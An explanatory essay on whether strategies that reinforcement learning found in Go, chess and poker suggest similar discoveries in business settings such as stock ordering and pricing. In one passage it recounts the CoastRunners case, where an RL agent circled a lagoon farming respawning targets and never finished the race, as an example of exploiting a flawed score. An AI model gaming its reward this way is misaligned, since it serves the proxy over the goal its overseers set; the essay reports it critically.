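# Does the discovery of new strategies in closed games predict the same in open-ended economic settings?

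## What are closed games, open-ended economies and new strategies?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a computer program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In board and card games, programs trained this way have found strategies that experts did not know and later adopted. Firms now use RL methods to order stock, set prices and bid for advertising space, and researchers have let AI agents run small shops. People disagree about whether the game results give any reason to expect similar discoveries in business, partly because they mean different things by the question.

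In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that proved decisive. Professional commentators first took it for a mistake, as DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). In April 2025 the Chinese retailer Alibaba put a learned policy in charge of ordering most products on its Tmall site. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that goods then spent a day or two less in the warehouse, while products ran out about as often as before. Both are successes for reinforcement learning, but AlphaGo changed what experts believe about Go, while the ordering policy did a familiar job somewhat better.

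### How a program learns by trial and error

Take a shopkeeper who sells one product and sets one price each morning. Before choosing, she looks at what she can see: the day of the week, the stock on the shelf, yesterday's sales. This is her observation. The price is her action and the day's profit is her reward. Her policy is the rule that takes her from what she observes to a price. An RL program in her place starts with a poor policy, perhaps a random one, posts prices, records the profits, and shifts the policy towards the prices that did well. Its aim is the total over many days, usually written as

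r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the first day's profit, r₂ the second day's, and so on, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant profit count a little less. The later terms matter because today's price has effects tomorrow. A deep discount may produce a fine Monday and also teach customers to wait for the next one.

Suppose the goods cost her 6 apiece and she has always charged 10, selling 20 a day for a profit of 80. At a price of 12 she would sell 15 and make 90, but she can't learn this from her records. To find out, she must charge 12 for a while, and she will probably also try 14, sell 5, and make only 40. Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn what they lead to, and in a real shop it costs money.

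A simulator removes that cost by calculating what would follow from any action, so an agent (a program that observes and acts) can practise on a million simulated trading days overnight. The rules of Go are enough to build a simulator, since they fix exactly what the board looks like after each move and who has won at the end. But to simulate the shop, somebody has to specify how many customers would buy at a price of 12, which is what the shopkeeper wanted to find out.

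An agent learning a game also needs an opponent. In self-play, it plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the opposition improves as the agent does. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Two copies of a pricing program could compete across a simulated street in the same way. This would give each copy a rival, but it would not supply the customers.

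### From chess to founding a company

A closed game is a task with fixed, known rules, a fixed set of moves, an exact simulator and an agreed score. An open-ended economic setting is a market or firm whose possible actions, participants and rules can change, and whose results are only partly observed.

(AI researchers also use "open-ended" in another sense. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended, from the point of view of some observer, if its products keep getting harder to predict from any fixed stock of past examples and yet become easier to predict as the observer studies more of them. By that definition AlphaGo is open-ended, because during training it kept producing policies that were new to experts and that experts could learn from. Their term describes the learner. Here the term describes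 the setting, and Go is a closed game however inventive the program that plays it.)

The rules matter most because the simulator depends on them. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026), the economist Pranjal Rawat says RL researchers have traditionally enjoyed "simulator omnipotence", meaning that they own the process that generates their data and can produce millions of practice runs at almost no cost. Outside games, researchers often lack this control. One of the main points of *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early catalog of the obstacles, is that many real systems have no simulator and are hard to simulate, so all exploration has to happen on the live system.

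The set of actions also differs. A chess player picks from a few dozen legal moves, while the shopkeeper can change her price, bundle goods, move to another street, sue her supplier or shut for the winter. Firms that use RL mostly deal with this by closing the setting themselves. In the deployments that Rawat surveys, the program controls one narrow component, such as the parameters of an existing bidding rule, and the firm's older systems do the rest. This makes learning feasible but rules out most of the surprising things the program might have done.

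Settings also differ in how much the agent can see. A chess player can see the whole board. A poker player can't see the other players' cards, which makes poker a case of partial observation, meaning that the agent cannot see everything that determines the outcome. In a market, a seller can't see things like rivals' costs or the customers who looked at the price and left, and unlike poker hands, this information is not revealed afterwards.

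Feedback is slower and harder to attribute in business than in Go. A Go game ends with a clear result, while a price change may hurt a firm a year later, after the firm has changed many other things. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) includes long or unknown delays among its nine challenges.

The other participants adapt in both games and markets, but their interests conflict to different degrees. Chess and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Most markets are general-sum games. The players can gain or lose together, as when two shops both profit from high prices or both suffer in a price war. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. A general-sum game can have several equilibria, some much better for everyone than others, so a strategy's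 value depends heavily on what the other participants do.

The last element is the score, and the textbook measure is hard to use even for something as simple as stock. It charges the firm a cost b for each unit of unmet demand and a cost h for each unit left over at the end of the day. Xie and colleagues explain that Alibaba could not readily put figures on b and h, and could not observe unmet demand once an item had sold out. The firm therefore scores its policies on a weighted mixture of how often items run out and how long they sit in the warehouse. Which policy is best depends on the weights someone chose.

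Psychologists describe the combined effect of these differences by calling a learning environment kind or wicked. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, a paper by Robin Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer, separates the setting where someone acquires information from the setting where they apply it. The environment is kind when the two match closely and wicked when they do not. Closed games are about as kind as an environment gets, because practice and competition follow the same rules.

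None of this divides the world neatly in two. Six tasks, from the most closed to the most open, show how the features change.

| Task | Simulator | Hidden from the agent | Who else adapts | Measure of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Exact | Nothing | One opponent | Win, draw or loss |
| Poker | Exact | Other players' cards | One or more opponents | Chips won |
| StarCraft (a real-time war game) | Exact | Whatever the agent's units cannot see | One opponent, in the usual match | Win or loss |
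| Warehouse ordering | Approximate, from past demand | Sales lost while an item was out of stock | Suppliers, slowly | Less stock without more empty shelves |
| Live pricing | A guess about untried prices | Rivals' costs, what customers would have paid | Customers and rivals | Profit, over a period the firm must choose |
| Founding a company | None | Most of what matters | Everyone, including firms that do not exist yet | Whatever the owners want, often known years later |

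StarCraft shows that a very hard game can still be closed. It closely resembles business, with hidden information, a huge number of possible actions and decisions made under time pressure. But it is a closed game because anyone can run another match and the program will report the winner.

Warehouse ordering is closer to a closed game than one might expect. Customers mostly do not know or care how many units are in the back room, so demand does not depend on how much the firm ordered. Maggiar, Andaz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* that a firm can therefore replay last year's demand against any ordering policy and see how the policy would have done. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, used corrected historical records as their simulator. The records need correcting because they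 show sales rather than demand, and sales stop when the shelf is empty. Alibaba extrapolates the missing demand from the time of day at which the item ran out.

The same method fails for pricing, because last year's records show what customers did at last year's prices, and a new price would have changed what they did. Founding a company is even further from a closed game, since the founder has to decide what the product is and who it is for before setting a price. Hassabis makes a similar distinction within games. He thinks true invention would mean creating a game as deep as Go, whereas AlphaGo only found a new way to play Go.

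### What counts as a new strategy

A new strategy is a way of acting that specialists did not know or had rejected, and that works when tested. A candidate strategy has to pass three tests.

Whether specialists really didn't know a strategy needs to be checked, and a chess study shows one way to do it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the inner workings of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself chess. They kept only ideas that carried information absent from a collection of human games and that a second program could learn. They then showed example positions to four top grandmasters, who afterwards became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. An idea's absence from the games is imperfect evidence that humans didn't know it, since masters may have considered and rejected it. The definition therefore includes rejected strategies,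 such as very large bets in poker, which strong players viewed poorly until a program showed how to use them. This test is harder to run in business because firms keep their methods private. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that published accounts of large ordering systems, including their own, omit many details for confidentiality.

The strategy must also beat a fair opponent. In a firm, the opponent is the incumbent rule, the method the firm already uses. The best evidence comes from a field experiment, which compares the new policy with the old one in live operation, using either random assignment or matched groups. Our shopkeeper could toss a coin each morning to choose between her old price and the program's. Many firms cannot do exactly this, and Rawat describes companies that instead alternate policies by time slot, or compare the change in the affected products with the change in similar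 products over the same weeks.

Such a comparison is easy to get wrong. For its pilot, Alibaba picked the 10% of its international products with the most room for improvement, and stock time fell by nine and a half days relative to the rest. When the policy was applied to all the international products, the estimated reduction was one day. Comparing a new policy with a poorly tuned existing one also makes the new policy look better than it is. Rawat notes that on classic inventory problems, a well-tuned base-stock policy, which sets a target level and orders whatever is missing, beats standard RL methods used without adaptation.

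Finally, the strategy must not depend on a flaw in the scoring. The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell in *AI Finds A Way* how an RL agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. It circled there, on fire and crashing into other boats, and never finished the race, but it scored 20 percent higher than human players. Chess doesn't have this problem, because checkmate is the whole aim of the game. Points in CoastRunners were a stand-in for racing well, and almost every score in business is a stand-in for some other goal. For example, an ordering policy judged only on how little stock it held would score very well if it left the shelves empty.

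These tests exclude several things that often pass for discovery, including rediscovery. Dharna and colleagues describe small RL agents that found tit-for-tat on their own. Game theorists had studied this strategy, cooperating until the other player cheats, for decades. Another group of agents found a form of extortion in repeated games that theorists had identified only within the previous ten years or so. If the dates had been slightly different, a machine would have found it first. Rediscovery is therefore decent evidence that a method can make discoveries, even though it adds nothing to what specialists know.

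A better-tuned version of a known rule does not qualify either, however much money it saves. Alibaba's policy is an example. Its designers built in the base-stock rule, which sets each order to a target minus the stock already held or on its way, or to zero if the result is negative. The program learns the target, which moves with promotions, seasons and demand forecasts. Xie and colleagues point out that the network could in principle learn its way around this structure, but shorter storage times alone do not show that it did.

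Some behavior surprises only the people who built the system. The tit-for-tat agents surprised their developers, but a game theorist would have recognized the strategy at once. Hughes and colleagues point out that novelty depends on the observer. In their example, a series of aircraft designs might be new to an engineering student but familiar to a much more advanced alien. For a claim about pricing, the relevant observer is someone who sets prices for a living.

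### Three meanings of "predicts"

The claim that discoveries in Go predict discoveries in markets may mean only that learning methods can in principle find things experts do not know. One clear case is enough to show this, and games provide several. These cases are reason to give up the view that a program can only recombine what people have taught it. But showing that discovery is possible does not establish how often or where it will happen.

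They may instead mean that methods which discovered new strategies in games will also do so in markets. Testing this claim requires evidence from learned policies used in supply chains, pricing and advertising auctions, judged by the three tests above, rather than from more games. It also requires some account of which features of games the methods relied on. Rawat's list of conditions for success in the field illustrates why those features matter. For instance, an RL method has nothing to learn from when decisions are rare or one-off, as many of a firm's most important decisions are.

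Or they may mean that an agent that scores well in games will do well in business. This is a claim about particular agents, so it hardly makes sense for AlphaGo, which can only play Go. It can be tested on language-model agents, in which a model trained on large amounts of text reads a situation and acts through software tools, because the same agent can play poker and run a shop. The test requires results for many agents on both kinds of task, and a check on whether game scores predict business performance better than general ability alone does. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether the agents had discovered new strategies in business, because a shop can prosper through sensible ordering and prompt replies to customers, which other shopkeepers already know about.

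## What did agents discover in Go and chess?

The usual example of a game-playing program's discovery is a move AlphaGo made on March 10, 2016, in the second of its five games against Lee Sedol. The move deserves its fame, but the corner play of AlphaGo's successor is better evidence of discovery, and chess is a harder case than Go.

### Move 37

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down toward the edge. The opponent can respond by crawling along underneath and taking the territory there, and a shoulder hit on a higher line gives up more territory. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver, who was in Seoul with DeepMind's team, says children learning Go are taught to play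 a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Lee says in Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* that he had thought of the program as a mere calculating machine until he saw this move.

AlphaGo chose its moves by looking ahead through possible continuations, of which there are far too many to check. DeepMind had trained one network on human games to predict the next move, and the search used those predictions to decide where to look. Another network, which learned from games the program played against itself, estimated who would win from a given position. At each step the search followed the move with the highest value of

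Q + c · P / (1 + N)

where Q is the average result of the continuations tried so far after that move, P is the probability that the human-trained network gave it, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and c is a factor that grows slowly as the search goes on.

In its 2016 account of the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Such a move starts with a search bonus a thousand times smaller than that of a move with a probability of 1 in 10. But the bonus for a popular move shrinks every time the search tries it, so the search can eventually try an unlikely move, and after that the move's estimated value, Q, counts for more. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that Q must have been very high to overcome such a low prior probability, P. So the part of AlphaGo that imitated people made the search less likely to consider the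 move, and AlphaGo chose it because of lookahead and what it had learned from self-play.

An improbable move isn't necessarily a good one, since a random blunder is improbable too. Google gives the same 1 in 10,000 probability for Lee's move 78 in game four, the only game he won. There is better evidence for the quality of AlphaGo's move from KataGo, a later superhuman program. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played AlphaGo's move.

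Move 37 may have mattered less to the result than its reputation implies, although Hassabis calls it decisive. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, ran the game through KataGo and found that AlphaGo's chance of winning rose most sharply at move 50. Lee played that move, and it was probably a mistake.

### AlphaGo Zero and the corners

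One good move is weak evidence of a strategy. Joseki, the standard sequences of play in the corners of the board, are a better place to look. Players have refined them over many centuries, and students learn them by heart.

AlphaGo Zero, the successor that DeepMind described in 2017, learned from self-play alone, without any human games. Silver says that over 40 days of training, the program discovered all the joseki that people play, then replaced some of them, including one built on a knight's-move pincer, with variations that humans did not know. He adds that these variations have become the norm in top competition and that professionals now study them.

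The rediscovery makes the later departures more convincing. A program that starts from random play and reaches the same patterns that generations of masters settled on is responding to the same features of the game as they were. When it later drops one of those patterns, the reason can't be that it never found the pattern.

Silver helped build the program, and his "all", said in an interview, may be an exaggeration. But the game records are consistent with his general account. Cerioli and colleagues cite research by Beheim in which professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then settled down.

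### Did professionals play better afterward?

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo to generate 10,000 game patterns for each move, 58 billion in total, and scored the move as

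quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's choice − win rate after the human's choice)

with both rates in percent. If KataGo's choice would win 52% of the time and the professional's 49%, the professional scores 97.

To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game. If the first nine moves had occurred in some earlier game but the first ten had not, move 10 was the novel move, and the game scored 60 − 10 = 50. An earlier novel move gives a higher score.

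The quality of play barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Novelty rose at the same time, even though the growing stock of old games makes it harder every year to play something new early on. The two changes are connected. Before AlphaGo, a novel move was on average about 0.61 percentage points worse than a familiar one, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterward, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, which cut the gap to 0.09. Each player makes 30 of these moves in a game, so a difference of about half a point per move adds up.

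The novelty score is a crude measure of discovery. Shin and colleagues report that 99% of games differ from all earlier games by move 21, so almost every game contains a "novel" move, but few of those moves are interesting strategies. The quality score has a different weakness because an engine, KataGo, assigns it. A player who copies KataGo gets full marks by definition, yet KataGo has blind spots, as later defeats of strong Go programs by odd play showed. Still, after six flat decades, quality scores rose just as strong Go programs arrived, and it is hard to think of another cause for that timing. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the novelty caused the improvement or merely accompanied it.

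### Memorized or understood?

Professionals train with engines every day, so the obvious suspicion is that they have learned the engines' openings by heart. Shin and colleagues ran five checks on this:

- About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's first choice. With those removed, the other 60% still improved after 2016.
- Quality rose in moves 21 to 50 as well, where almost every whole-board position is new to the player.
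- Players got better at answering an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.
- Novel moves came earlier even when they were not the moves KataGo would have chosen.
- The researchers added 600,000 engine moves to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that copied engine moves would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

This is good evidence against players simply reciting whole openings, but weaker evidence against their recalling smaller patterns. A joseki occupies one corner, so a player can recall it after move 20, even in a whole-board position that nobody has ever seen. Players can also study the right answer to common departures. And if someone remembers a move from a different engine, or one that KataGo ranks second, the first check counts it as the player's own idea. Cerioli and colleagues also cite work by Choi and others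 in which exposure to AI led players to converge on fewer patterns, as would happen if they were memorizing the engines' top-ranked moves.

Their own study, from October 2026, looks beyond the opening. It measures what they call strategic tension, the degree to which the fate of one part of the board depends on other parts. KataGo predicts who will end up owning each point. The researchers then add a stone at random, several times over, and record how the predictions shift for each group of stones and each unsettled area. The link between two of these, i and j, has the strength

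w = e^(−d/L) · |average of ΔᵢΔⱼ| · √(EᵢEⱼ) / 19

where d is the distance between them, L sets how fast influence fades with distance, Δ is the shift in predicted ownership, and E reflects things like how close a group is to capture or how large an area is. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these links, a single number that is high when many parts of the board hang on one another at once.

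They applied this to professional games from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension rose over the period, peaked in 2016–2019 and stayed high. General improvement probably doesn't explain the rise, because tension falls as players get stronger, from beginners to the top amateur ranks. Copying engines' surface habits doesn't explain it either, because engines in computer tournaments play far from the previous move and avoid contact, while modern professionals have moved slightly in the opposite direction.

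But the rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues connect this to early search-based programs such as Crazy Stone. That link is doubtful, because Google DeepMind says the best programs before AlphaGo played at amateur level, and it is not obvious what professionals would have learned from them. Some of the rise probably came from human players.

The study's title also overstates what its data show. In positions that either side could still win, professionals after 2016 made a serious error (one losing more than three points) on 4.4% of moves, compared with 2.1% for the tournament engines. The human rate was almost zero for the first 40 moves, reached 5–10% in the middle of the game and approached 15% near the end. Memorized openings, fatigue, time pressure or harder positions would each produce a curve like this. Without the same curve for professionals before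 2016, we cannot tell whether players now handle complex positions better or only reach them more often.

A few complete games provide some evidence of real understanding. The writer Frank Lantz reports that in 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo played KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start, and won two games out of three. Memorizing openings would not be enough to win a whole game against an engine that strong. But this was one exceptional player over three games, and showing a gain would require a comparable match from before 2016.

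These findings don't establish what percentage of the improvement came from memory. Memory probably explains much of the change in the first 20 moves, but players probably also absorbed some judgment they can use elsewhere, since they improved in too many unfamiliar situations for recall to cover them all. The split matters less than it might seem for the question of discovery, because a joseki that a professional has merely memorized still came from the program.

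### AlphaZero's chess

Chess professionals were used to superhuman programs long before AlphaZero, so the period before it is not a clean baseline. The older engines relied on human rules of thumb and very fast calculation, while AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing itself. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, with 155 wins, 6 losses and the rest drawn.

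As in Go, much of what AlphaZero learned about chess was already familiar to humans. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) found many human chess concepts inside the network, although it was trained without human games. According to The Decoder's summary of the paper, the network first learned the values of the pieces, then gained basic opening knowledge in a burst, and then refined its opening theory over a long period.

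Players who studied AlphaZero's games also noticed that it advances the pawns at the edges of the board, a theme of *Game Changer* by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan that Schut and colleagues mention in their 2023 preprint. AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to how many pieces it has, and it switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. Game records show a change in how professionals play Go, but whether chess professionals have taken up AlphaZero's ideas is an open question.

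The best evidence for new chess knowledge is therefore an experiment. The published version of the work, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, defines a concept as a direction in the network's internal space. Each position produces a long list of numbers, z, inside the network. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines it had considered, and looked for a vector v, with as few active entries as possible, such that

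v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(inferior line)

at every step. Most of the vectors they found were useless. The teaching test, with an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero as the student, removed 97.6% of them, and the comparison with human games removed 27.1% of the rest.

One of the surviving concepts is a new combination of two old ideas, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. In an opening position, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking a small pawn move, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakens Black's king just enough that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade, and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster did not see that the two ideas worked together in this position.

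Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on 13 concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts, without being told which concept each puzzle tested.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

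The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The later puzzles were new, so the players can't have memorized the answers, and on this point the chess study is more informative than the Go data. But "correct" meant agreeing with AlphaZero, and the players may have learned only that the natural move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and call the result a proof of concept. For comparison, they also had their machine student study random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned less. They didn't run this comparison with the grandmasters, and doing so would be the obvious next step.

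### The verdict for each game

The Go discoveries pass all three tests. Specialists had rejected the fifth-line shoulder hit and, if Silver is right, did not know AlphaGo Zero's corner variations. The opposition was fair, since Lee had won 18 world titles before losing the match 4–1, and professionals have since used the new corner play against one another with their own results at stake. Neither discovery exploited a flaw in the scoring, because winning the game is the whole objective. The corner variations are the stronger example because players can reuse them.

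Chess comfortably passes two tests. AlphaZero beat the best available opponent, and Schut and colleagues note that Lc0, an open-source program built on the same design, still competes at the highest level. Scoring is no more of a problem than it is in Go. Novelty is less certain. Most of AlphaZero's ideas were already known, but it uses them where a strong player would not think to. In one late layer of the network, AlphaZero's games span only about 5% more dimensions than grandmasters' games. This measure is rough, but it suggests that AlphaZero added modestly to what people knew. On balance, chess passes the novelty test too, mainly because four of the best players in the world missed most of the moves that used these ideas and described some of them as new.

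## What did agents discover in poker, StarCraft and Diplomacy?

Go and chess lack two things that matter in markets, hidden information and the need for allies. Poker and StarCraft have hidden information, and Diplomacy players have to find allies they can trust for a while. Agents have beaten strong humans at all three games. The evidence that they found new strategies is good for poker and weak for StarCraft. For Diplomacy, it depends on whether human opponents would keep making the same misjudgment.

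### How Libratus learned poker

In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player combines two private cards with up to five shared face-up cards over four rounds of betting. A player facing a bet can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise. Players can bet up to their entire stack of chips. Opponents soon learn to fold to someone who bets only with strong hands, so good players also bluff, and much of their skill lies in bluffing at the right rate.

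AlphaGo could search for the best move in a position, but in poker, where players can't see each other's cards, the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it, as Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018). Bluffing, for example, makes money if done occasionally but loses money if done constantly. The program therefore has to learn how often to take each action with each possible hand, and the natural goal is an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows one and plays each seat equally often cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

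Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, of Carnegie Mellon University, built their program Libratus on a method called counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays simulated hands against itself. After each one it goes back over one player's decisions and works out what the alternatives would have earned. For each action a, it keeps a running total called regret:

R(a) ← R(a) + v(a) − v̄

Here v(a) is what the action would have earned, and v̄ is the average of v(a) over all actions, weighted by the probabilities the player was using. In the most common version, the player then picks each action with probability proportional to its total regret, ignoring any action whose total is negative.

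Suppose a player starts by folding, calling and raising equally often, and in one situation these actions would have earned 0, −3 and 6 chips. Subtracting the average of 1 from each makes the totals −1, −4 and 5, so the player raises next time. But the opponent is learning by the same rule and starts to call those raises, so raising earns less and its total falls. The two strategies keep changing, but their averages over all the simulated hands approach an equilibrium.

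This is self-play from the rules alone, and it needs no neural network. Dharna and colleagues describe Libratus as neural-network-based, which is a mistake. (DeepStack, a poker program from the same period, did use one.)

The full two-player game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to visit even once. Brown and Sandholm solved a smaller version, which treats similar hands and similar bets as identical, and used the solution as a rough plan. From the third betting round on, Libratus recalculated the rest of the hand in much finer detail during play. This greatly improved its results, which poker researchers measure in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a compulsory bet that one player posts before the cards are dealt. Against the previous best program, the rough plan alone lost by 8, give or take 15, which is effectively a tie. With recalculation, Libratus won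 by 63, give or take 28.

A third component used the human opponents' bets to find gaps in the rough plan. Each night during a match, it identified bet sizes that they had used often and that the plan did not cover well, and computed proper responses to about three of them.

### The 2017 match

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialized in two-player poker. The players shared $200,000 according to their results, which gave them good reason to try. Libratus won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, or $14.70 when the big blind is $100, and finished ahead of each player individually.

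Even a lead over many thousands of poker hands can be luck. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a 95% margin of about 80 on either side of the 147. The calculation treats the hands as independent, although both sides adapted during the match. The result is strong enough that any dependence between hands probably doesn't matter.

The opponents also had an unusual advantage. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Brown says his team gave the players a log each evening of every hand the program had held. A player normally sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. The professionals lost even though they could study exactly when Libratus had bluffed.

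### Why bet ten times the pot?

The size of some of Libratus's bets struck the professionals most. Brown says that with $100 in the pot, people would bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if they felt adventurous, while Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. A player holding the second-best possible hand might then spend five minutes wondering whether the program had the best one.

In poker, an overbet is a bet larger than the pot. Good players had mostly avoided very large overbets because they associated them with bad players, who push all their chips in for no reason. But even a small model shows why such bets can work.

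Let the pot be 1. The bettor holds either the best possible hand or nothing, with equal probability, and the caller has a middling hand that beats only a bluff. The bettor can bet an amount s or decline to bet, and there is no further betting.

Take the caller's side first. Calling wins the pot and the bet, 1 + s, if the bettor is bluffing, and loses s otherwise. If a fraction b of bets are bluffs, the caller breaks even when

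b(1 + s) = (1 − b)s, so b = s / (1 + 2s)

With fewer bluffs than this the caller should always fold, and with more the caller should always call. Now the bettor's side. A bluff wins 1 if the caller folds and loses s if the caller calls. If the caller calls with probability c, bluffing breaks even when

(1 − c) = cs, so c = 1 / (1 + s)

At these rates neither player can gain by changing alone. A bettor with nothing earns zero on average. A bettor with the best hand wins the pot every time and also collects s whenever the caller calls, for a total of 1 + s/(1 + s). The two cases are equally likely, so the bettor's average is

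½ (1 + s / (1 + s))

| Bet, as a multiple of the pot | How often the caller calls | Bluffs as a share of bets | Bettor's average winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bet | – | – | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 25% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 9% | 48% | 0.95 |

A larger bet is always better for the bettor here. The caller hardly ever calls the largest bet, but this lets the bettor bluff with almost every worthless hand. When the bet is ten times the pot, nearly half the bets are bluffs, and the caller still can't profit by calling more often.

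If this were all there was to poker, everyone would bet everything. In a real hand, the bettor is rarely certain of being ahead. Suppose that with some small probability q the caller secretly holds an even better hand, and always calls with it. The same algebra then gives a best bet of

s = 1/√(2q) − 1

The best bet is exactly the size of the pot if the caller has the better hand one time in eight, but nine times the pot if that happens one time in 200. The right bet can therefore be normal-sized or enormous, depending on a probability that is hard to judge at the table.

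### What did the program add?

Libratus did not originate the idea of betting this way, which follows from a page of algebra, and it was not the first program to do it. *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015) describes a match between four professionals and Claudico, an earlier program from the same university. Claudico sometimes bet ten times the pot. One of the professionals, Doug Polk, said that betting $19,000 to win $700 "just isn't something that a person would do." The humans finished $732,713 ahead over 80,000 hands, or about $9 a hand, which was close enough to be a statistical tie.

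Brown and Sandholm took most of Libratus's bet sizes from those that leading programs had often used in earlier competitions, and the algorithm then chose which to use and when.

The toy game has two kinds of hand and one decision. In the real game, a player has to work out which hands to overbet, in which situations, and how many bluffs to mix in. Libratus calculated these details for a game far too large to solve on paper. Its win also gave people a reason to believe the answer. Professionals had watched Claudico make huge bets and fail to win, and could reasonably dismiss those bets as a bug. Two years later they lost heavily to Libratus, which made such bets well.

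Brown says that overbetting was one of the main things the players said they would do more of after the match, and that it has become much more popular in high-stakes games. He built the program, so he isn't an independent source, and Libratus probably shares the credit. Jason Les, who played against both programs, says in Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI* that players were betting more aggressively because of commercial analysis software such as PioSOLVER. He gives the example of first-round re-raises, which were often 50% larger than before. Computers did change how people play, but nobody has separated the effect of one famous match from that of software players could use at home every day.

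Overbetting still counts as a new strategy because the definition includes strategies that specialists had rejected. It won chips, which are what a poker player wants, from some of the best players in the world. As a discovery, it differs from AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences because a theorist could have told the professionals beforehand that a huge bet must be right in some situations.

### Six players

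In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average. That guarantee disappears with three or more players. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain why with a game in which lemonade sellers each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each seller works out an equilibrium alone and takes a place in it, the sellers will probably end up unevenly spaced, and at least one would have done better in a different spot. Real shops face a similar problem when they choose locations.

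Brown and Sandholm's six-player program, Pluribus, used the regret method even though there was no proof that it would work. In one test, a single copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. It won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the other test, five copies played 5,000 hands against Darren Elias and another 5,000 against Chris Ferguson. Pluribus won 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

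These margins are much less certain than the Libratus result. A conventional 95% interval around the 48 runs from about −1 to 97, and the result is statistically significant because Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether the program was winning. Ferguson's individual loss of 25, with a standard error of 20, could easily be bad luck. But both experiments favored Pluribus, and a statistical correction had already removed much of the luck of the cards, so Pluribus was probably better than its opponents, though by an uncertain amount.

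Pluribus learned without human data, so its play provides a check on conventional poker wisdom. Players consider "limping," or entering the first round by calling the big blind rather than raising, a mistake for everyone except the player in the small blind, who has already paid half of it. Pluribus tried limping early in its training and gradually stopped, except when it was in the small blind. As with the Go corners, this agreement makes the program's departures from human practice more interesting.

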